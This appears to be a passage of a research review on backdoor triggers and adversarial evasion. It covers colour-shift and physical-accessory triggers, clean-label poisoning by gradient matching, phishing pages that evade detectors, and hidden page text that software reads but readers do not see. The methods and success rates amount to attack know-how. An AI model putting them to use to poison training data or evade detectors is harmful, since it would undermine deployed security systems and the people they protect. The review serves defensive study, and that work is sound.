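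A pattern different from the original trigger can also activate a backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each picture that pushed the network's representation in the same direction as the original trigger. On one CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor, these alternative triggers succeeded 99.8% of the time. After two standard repairs had reduced the original triggers' success rate to roughly chance, the alternatives still succeeded 63% to 87% of the time.

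It is unclear how much of this success depends on the backdoor. The perturbations are tailored to each picture, as in an evasion attack, and an ordinary evasion attack aimed at the target label did about as well on many of the same models. The researchers checked that the original triggers did not work on unpoisoned models, but running the tailored attack on those models would be a more informative control. The perturbation budget was 32/255, four times the strength at which people usually notice a change, so these triggers are distinguishable.

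### Triggers that cover the whole image

Some triggers change the whole picture, so their size and position can't be varied. They can still be human-invariant if they preserve the features people use to recognise the object.

In *Color Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues shift the colour of the whole picture. The trigger is three numbers, t = (t₁, t₂, t₃), which the attacker adds to the three colour values of every pixel. People tend to classify objects by shape rather than colour, so they should still recognise a dog when the whole picture is slightly greener.

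Large shifts make the picture look unreal, but small ones are hard for a model to learn. The researchers therefore used a search program that tries many shifts and scores each by how easily a partly trained model learns it. The program penalises a shift if its PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS score crosses a limit. With 5% of the training data poisoned and mislabelled, the best shifts succeeded 96.3% to 99.7% of the time on four image datasets, compared with 83.5% to 92.0% for randomly chosen shifts.

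Without a position, the trigger is much less sensitive to the changes that defeat a corner patch. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues shrank and padded the triggered pictures in one test and compressed them as JPEG files in another:

| Trigger | No change to the picture | After shrinking and padding | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.98% | 75.2% | 41.6% |
| Blended picture | 96.0% | 17.3% | 16.7% |
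| Warp | 96.1% | 57.1% | 13.1% |
| Colour shift | 97.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |

A defender can instead shift each input's colours at random, but this gave unstable results because it helps only when the shift happens to cancel the trigger. Varying hue and saturation during training still left attack success rates between 82% and 97% on CIFAR-10, depending on the colour system the attacker used.

Someone with both pictures would see that their colours differ, so the colour shift is not indistinguishable. Jiang and colleagues claim only that it is non-suspicious, meaning that a defender without the original would not notice it. Liu and colleagues' tests of a similar trigger, an Instagram filter, support this distinction. People nearly always spotted the filter when the picture was next to the original, but found the picture suspicious only about a third of the time when they saw it alone.

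People still classify an image correctly after the colour shift only if colour does not determine the class. The shift would be a poor trigger for a classifier that separates red traffic lights from green ones or ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. A warp keeps the colours but bends the shapes, so people may misclassify the image where classes differ by a small detail of shape. Limits on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS do not rule out either problem, because none of these scores depends on which classes the model has to separate.

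Faint whole-image triggers can also need more poisoned data than a patch. When Abad and colleagues poisoned 2% of the data, the highest success rate was 99% for a patch, 90% for a faint pattern specific to each picture and 59% for a warp. At 0.5%, the faint pattern reached at most 50% and the warp 12%. The researchers mostly retrained only the last layers of existing networks, which they found makes backdoors harder to plant than training from scratch. The colour shift partly avoids the need for more poisoned data because it is a fairly large change, though people may accept it as ordinary lighting or a camera setting.

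### Trigger types and the three demands

Papers often rate a trigger's visibility on a single scale. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), for instance, rates blended pictures as "medium" and both physical and semantic triggers as "low". A physical trigger is a real object that may be in full view of the camera, so "low" makes sense only if it means that people do not find the object odd. The table below separates the three demands. Its entries assume that people see the triggered picture without its label. Entries without a direct human test are inferences from the sizes, strengths and related tests above.

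| Trigger | Human-invariant? | Indistinguishable? | Non-suspicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright patch in an empty corner | Yes | No | Seldom, unless such marks are common in the setting |
| Patch over the part that fixes the class | No | No | Possibly, if the result looks like an ordinary member of another class |
| Faint patch in the corners | Yes | Only if it is below the level people can detect | Usually |
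| Faint computed noise over the whole image | Usually, but less reliably if the attacker computes it with a robust model | Seldom at 4/255 or above | Depends on strength |
| Second picture blended into the whole image | Yes while it is faint | Seldom at the strengths tested | Seldom at the strengths tested |
| Slight warp | Yes, unless a small detail of shape fixes the class | No at the strength tested | Sometimes; people caught signs with bent edges |
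| Colour shift | Yes, unless colour fixes the class | No | Often, if the shift is moderate |
| Ordinary object, such as glasses or a dog's harness | Yes, if it leaves enough of the subject visible | No | Yes, where people expect the object |
| Full-size picture of the target class | No | No | Yes, if it looks like a real input |

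## Physical triggers and attacks on deployed systems

Most of the triggers compared so far were edits to image files. An attacker who can only change what is in front of a camera has to put the trigger in the scene, and cannot fully control the size, angle or brightness at which the camera records it.

### What a camera does to a trigger

Faint patterns seldom survive in a physical scene. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range, and a passing shadow can easily change a surface's brightness by more than that. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) lists changing light, printing, surface materials and obstructions as reasons why a pattern blended into a picture fails in a physical scene. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes noise spread over a whole image as practically impossible to produce physically. The survey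 *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that methods that make a trigger harder to see often also make it more fragile.

Physical triggers are therefore usually visible objects, such as stickers, glasses or clothing, but a visible trigger can still fail. Liu, Qiao and colleagues trained object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture, on 640×640-pixel pictures with a patch in the top left corner. They then moved the patch at test time. For patches 10 to 40 pixels wide, the attack success rate averaged only about 4% over 144 positions across the picture. Even within an 80×80-pixel area around the original corner, it averaged 12.8% for a 10-pixel patch and 51.3% for a 50-pixel one. Changing the patch's size also weakened the attack. These limits matter for physical attacks because a person holding up an object cannot control its exact position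 in the picture the way someone editing the file can.

Their own attack uses a mug as the trigger. They photographed it from several angles and inserted it into the training pictures at various sizes and positions, so that the detector would learn the mug rather than a pattern in one corner. *BadDet+* (2026) describes a similar remedy for traffic signs. Doan and colleagues had found that backdoors trained with synthetic triggers worked poorly in physical scenes, and adding photographs of real triggers to the training data made the attack more effective.

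### Accessories on faces

Gu and colleagues' Post-it note and Chen and colleagues' reading glasses showed that physical triggers were possible, but only in small trials. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested them more systematically in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photographs of 10 volunteers, with and without seven accessories: dot stickers, sunglasses, two kinds of temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The poisoned samples were photographs of volunteers wearing an accessory, labeled with the wrong person's name.

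With a quarter of the training data poisoned, every accessory except the earrings reached an attack success rate of at least 95% on two of the three networks. On the third, these accessories all reached at least 94%, except the white tape, which reached 81%. The earrings reached only 58% to 85%. Wenger and colleagues traced this to the earrings' position at the edge of the face, because face-recognition models rely mostly on the centre.

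People also need the centre of the face to recognise someone, so an attack that covers it may fool them too. A colleague will probably still recognise a volunteer in sunglasses, but a guard comparing a stranger with a passport photograph may not. The model's errors are evidence of a human-invariant attack only if people can still identify the wearer.

### Physical triggers with correct labels

A person who checks the training data could catch poisoned samples like these, because the name does not match the face. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, asked whether a physical backdoor could work without wrong labels. (They later revised the paper as *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*.)

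Suppose an employee wants a face-recognition system to identify them as the chief executive when they put on sunglasses. The employee takes ordinary, correctly labelled photographs of the chief executive without sunglasses and adds computed noise to some of them. The most effective of the three methods in the study chooses this noise by "gradient matching", so that training on the altered photographs pushes the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on photographs of the employee in sunglasses, labelled as the chief executive. The noise stays in the training files, so the camera only has to capture the sunglasses.

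Dao and colleagues collected 21,238 photographs of 10 volunteers. Of these, 9,790 showed one of seven accessories used as triggers, and they used 8,104 to test whether other people or objects would set off the backdoor by accident. They also took 2,000 photographs of cats, three-quarters of them with a tennis ball, a phone or a book, and added them to a collection of mammal pictures. The table gives attack success rates for gradient matching with 10% of the target class poisoned.

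| Trigger | Source and target | Noise up to 8/255 | Noise up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Person 1 as person 7 | 98.0% | 100% |
| Sunglasses | Person 2 as person 0 | 0% | 99.4% |
| Sunglasses | Person 4 as person 3 | 48.9% | 98.6% |
| Sunglasses | Person 6 as person 8 | 21.8% | 98.3% |
| Sunglasses | Person 9 as person 5 | 51.4% | 97.8% |
| Tennis ball | Cat as tapir | 29.8% | 36.3% |
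| Tennis ball | Cat as sea lion | 22.1% | 23.6% |
| Tennis ball | Cat as fox | 20.5% | 17.8% |
| Tennis ball | Cat as kangaroo | 9.4% | 18.0% |
| Tennis ball | Cat as mongoose | 6.7% | 10.3% |

The attack on faces is reliable only at 16/255, which is twice the level that Redgrave and Czajka's participants usually noticed. A data inspector would probably still agree with the name on the photograph but might wonder about the noise. Dao and colleagues reduced this problem by making the noise smoother. For one pair of people at 8/255, this raised the attack's success rate from 51.9% to 97.8% and the PSNR from 29.8 to 36.9 decibels.

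The researchers think that sunglasses work better than the tennis ball because they hide the eyes and nose, while the ball leaves the cat's features in view. This is supported by another result, in which sunglasses made one volunteer much harder for an unpoisoned model to recognise than another, and the backdoor succeeded 99.0% of the time for the first and 86.8% for the second. Part of the attack's success may therefore come from hiding the person, as with the large patches of Saha and colleagues. Only a test on people could show whether they still recognise the wearer.

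No accessory worked best for everyone. With noise of 8/255, a face mask succeeded 93.7% of the time for one pair of people, a fake beard 71.1%, and a sticker 0%. For another pair, the beard succeeded 97.8% of the time, the sticker 65.1%, and the mask 58.5%. Results also varied between repeated tests, with sunglasses on person 9 succeeding 51.4% of the time in one set of runs and 25.3% in another with the same noise limit and share of poisoned data.

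Researchers also disagree about which accessories look ordinary. Dao and colleagues classed the hat, headband, earrings and fake beard as natural-looking, but not the sunglasses, whereas *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* gives sunglasses as an example of a trigger that would not arouse suspicion. Both could be right, since sunglasses look normal outdoors in the sun but odd at an indoor security desk.

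Another drawback of an ordinary object for the attacker is that other people may wear it. In the tests with sunglasses, the model identified 13.9% of photographs of people other than the intended attacker as the target. For the fake beard, the figure was 12.5%, and objects that merely resembled the beard activated the backdoor in 50.8% of photographs of the intended attacker. Enough such errors could lead someone to investigate. When Dao and colleagues designed the noise to prevent other wearers from activating the backdoor, the rates for other people fell to 2.5% with the sunglasses and 3.9% with the beard, but objects resembling the beard still activated the backdoor about half the time.

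### Triggers already in the scene

A semantic trigger is a feature that some unmodified inputs already contain. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) give the examples of a car in a rare colour and a film review that mentions a certain name. A backdoored model might classify every review that names a particular director as positive, even when the reviewer hated the film.

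The attacker does not have to alter the input when the model is in use, so x′ and x are the same and the human-invariance condition h*(x′) = h*(x) holds automatically. The attack only requires that people classify the input correctly and the model does not. The input will not look suspicious as long as such reviews or cars are plausible.

Like the clean-image attacks of Xu and colleagues, this backdoor lowers accuracy somewhat because some ordinary inputs also contain the trigger. If one review in 1,000 names the director and half of those are negative, accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points, which is easy to overlook. The drop would be obvious if half of all reviews named the director. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore require that only a small fraction of normal inputs contain the trigger.

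Training data can contain something like a semantic backdoor that nobody planted. One of Dao and colleagues' volunteers wore black glasses in most photographs. A model trained on the unpoisoned collection misidentified 26.2% of photographs of a different person in sunglasses as that volunteer. Adding 23 correctly labelled photographs of the volunteer in sunglasses raised the rate to 61.5%. The rate fell to 6.0% after the researchers removed the 34 photographs that most resembled the trigger, but removing 34 at random did not reduce it. An attacker could therefore search for such a coincidence and strengthen it with samples that look entirely normal.

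*CIS-BA* (2025) mentions object detector backdoors triggered by an object's rotation or by a combination of objects. These triggers may also occur naturally, although objects rarely appear at unusual angles in real scenes. Turning a car upside down doesn't change its correct label, but rotating an arrow on a road sign can change what the sign means.

### Whether attackers have to hide the change

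Even if attackers can make such triggers, they may not need them. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that most research on defences against evasion attacks did not match any real attacker's situation. These defences resist small changes to a picture the attacker is given. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that an attacker could attack only by making a change people can't distinguish from the original, and found no convincing example. They accepted that a less noticeable change can help attackers, who can deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone finds it.

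Their main example is the stop sign. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss it can cover it with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, unlike a carefully computed sticker. A self-driving car must cope with a missing stop sign anyway, because wind sometimes blows signs over.

The bag and the fallen sign fail the human-invariance condition because people can't read "stop" either. The classifier has made no error, but the car may still crash. The condition therefore suits a test of the classifier, but a safety test of the whole car also has to include changes that make the sign unreadable to people.

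Human-invariance holds better in the researchers' other examples. People who pirate sports broadcasts may crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen, but the match has to remain watchable. Someone who posts a compromising picture to harass a person has to get it past the filter while keeping the victim recognisable. The people who see that picture neither help the attacker nor try to stop the attack. In both cases, the attack can work even if people notice that the content has been altered.

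A voice assistant is a harder case. An attacker might hide a command to unlock a door in a voicemail or an advertisement. Earlier researchers had shown that some assistants obey sounds that people cannot understand, and that an attacker can change how a recording is transcribed while keeping the audio 99% similar to the clean version. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the disguise matters only if a bystander is listening and the assistant does not confirm the command aloud. If nobody is at home, the attacker can speak the command without disguising it.

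Some attackers want to fool people as well as machines, so inputs that are not human-invariant suit them better. At a checkpoint with a guard and a camera, a prosthetic mask that fools both is more useful than glasses that fool only the camera. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines gains little from a number plate that only a computer misreads, because a person can review the photograph. Spray or mud that makes the plate unreadable to everyone works better.

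The researchers also tested how well a defence against small changes works when the attacker only has to preserve the content. They altered only the background around handwritten digits, and a leading robust model, which resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, failed on every image. In a simpler test, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. These changes are obvious, but people can usually still read the digit.

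Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented on some points. He considers research on small changes useful as basic science that may later help security. He also thinks how much of the input space a model gets wrong matters less than whether attackers can easily find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. Errors caused by small computed changes often have these properties, so a model's resistance to such changes could matter even if no current attacker needs to be subtle.

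### What attackers do in practice

Evidence from working systems mostly supports the view that simple methods are enough. Most academic attacks calculate gradients to find the best change to an input. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found no incident involving such calculations or adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures.

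They also obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords or other private information. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 phishing pages and left them for experts to check. Most were unlike anything in its training data. Among the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small number and found tricks that phishers have used for decades. The pages included blurred logos and added background patterns, according to Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*

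Unlike the attacker in the stop-sign example, a phisher needs people to misclassify the input, because a page that they correctly label "phishing" is useless to the phisher. The page has to look ordinary to both its victims and the software, so the relevant condition is non-suspicion.

Yuan and colleagues tested this with 470 people in the United States. Each person rated 15 screenshots as legitimate or phishing. Half saw ordinary phishing pages among the legitimate ones, and the other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector, either in the researchers' laboratory or in real use.

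| Page | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | 86% to 88% |
| Ordinary phishing | 51% |
| Laboratory page with a new background, extra images or a visible password | 50% to 56% |
| Laboratory page with spelling mistakes | 85% |
| Real page that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

Three of the four laboratory changes fooled the detector without making people significantly more suspicious. The fourth, spelling mistakes, also fooled the detector but alerted most people. A small change can therefore raise much more suspicion than a large one, since a new background alters far more of the page than a few letters do. Only 3 of the 89 comments that the researchers analysed for pages with new backgrounds mentioned the background.

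Real phishers' pages fell in between, with people accepting them in 37% of judgements. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so unsuspecting users would probably accept more. The choice of brands may have affected the measured difference between real evasive pages and ordinary ones, because the real pages imitated only 8 of the 15 brands and some brands may be easier to judge.

Spam filters face similar attackers. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work on spammers who misspell words that filters associate with spam, and they show image advertisements that spammers created from scratch.

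Reports of attacks on other systems are harder to interpret. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases of supposedly real attacks and found that academics had staged some of them without malice, at times against working products. Such cases show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone would want to carry it out. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) still said there was no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a network-security system, but it took this claim from Apruzzese and colleagues rather than from a new search.

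### Text that software reads and people do not see

Changes that people cannot see are difficult to make when the input comes through a camera, but they are easy to make to a web page. A browser displays only part of what a page's code contains, while a detector may read all of it, so an attacker can change what the detector reads without changing anything on the screen.

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* gave contestants 10 phishing pages and 7 detection models. The rules required them to alter the pages' code so that the models accepted the pages but a browser displayed them exactly as before. A perfect solution needed at least 70 queries to the models. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and that both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an attack algorithm. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) later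 automated the task with a program that makes changes designed to preserve a page's appearance and function.

The same gap exists in any document format that can store text without displaying it, because a program that extracts the text receives words that a reader never sees. This complicates the human-invariance condition, since the person and the program do not judge the same input. The hidden words cannot change people's answer if they see only the displayed page, but might if they see the extracted text too. A test should therefore specify which version people judge. The displayed page is the natural choice if the software is supposed to decide as a reader would, but an inspector looking for tampering should also have the extracted text.

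### Who could see a poisoned sample

People's judgement matters most where they are at the scene with the attacker, like the guard at the gate or the bystander near the voice assistant, or where they check the data. For training data, it matters whether an attacker can get samples in and whether anybody then looks at them.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 6.6% said that outsiders could access their training data, and 4.7% said that outsiders could access both the training data and the inputs in use, which a typical backdoor attacker needs. But even among those who kept their training data closed, about 17% took more than half of their data from public sources, while 47.1% used no public data. Grosse and colleagues note that nobody knows what quality checks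 companies apply to public data.

Their survey also suggests that many experiments assume attackers can poison too much of the training data. Of 32 backdoor papers in an earlier review, 20 altered 10% to 30% of the training data. Few of the practitioners surveyed got that share of their data from public sources, and most got either none or a great deal of it there.

If nobody looks at the data, an attacker has no reason to keep the labels correct. Inspecting every example is often unrealistic. At five seconds per picture, the 3 million captioned photographs in Carlini and Terzis's experiment would take one person about two working years, and a billion would take about 700. Checking a random sample hardly helps. Only 75 of the 3 million pictures were poisoned, so a sample of 1,000 would have a 2.5% chance of including any of them.

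This is a good reason not to assume that a person will see every poisoned sample, but correct labels can still help an attacker, because software can choose which samples a person sees. The classifier used by Turner and colleagues placed enough mislabelled pictures in its first 300 to expose the attack, and a person can check 300 pictures in less than half an hour. Investigators may also search the data after a model has behaved strangely. In both cases a wrong label reveals the attack, but the person may dismiss the warning if the label is correct. The importance of the condition therefore depends less on the size of the collection than on whether anything directs a person to the poisoned samples.

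Some attackers can avoid tampering with the dataset. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov altered the training code so that it created poisoned samples during training and never stored them in the dataset. Someone would have to review the code to find the attack. An attacker can also publish a model that already contains a backdoor. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 48.1% of practitioners said that they fine-tune models from third parties. Neither method puts poisoned samples in the victim's dataset, so the attacker gains nothing by keeping their labels consistent.

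### What missing reports can show

The lack of reported incidents suggests that attackers do not often use computed perturbations in ways that people detect and publish. This is consistent with the fact that blurring logos and cropping videos takes little effort and still works. The lack of reports does not show that attackers ignore human-invariance, because people can still recognize a boxing match after it is cropped. It also does not show that evasion and poisoning never happen, and Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which practitioners reported both.

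How much we can infer from the lack of public reports depends on the chance that an attack leads to one. Somebody has to notice the error, recognise it as an attack, work out the method and be willing to publish it. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of being reported, 100 attacks would produce no reports about 37% of the time, and it would take about 300 attacks for that probability to fall below 5%. The 1% is only an illustration, but the real chance is probably lowest for attacks that people cannot see.

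The phishing data have a related gap, because the 9,000 pages were those that the company's detector classified with low confidence. A well-computed perturbation could have made the detector classify a phishing page as legitimate with high confidence, and the page would then not have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". A company could learn more by having people label a random sample of the pages that its detector accepted with high confidence, then examining the code of any that turn out to be phishing.
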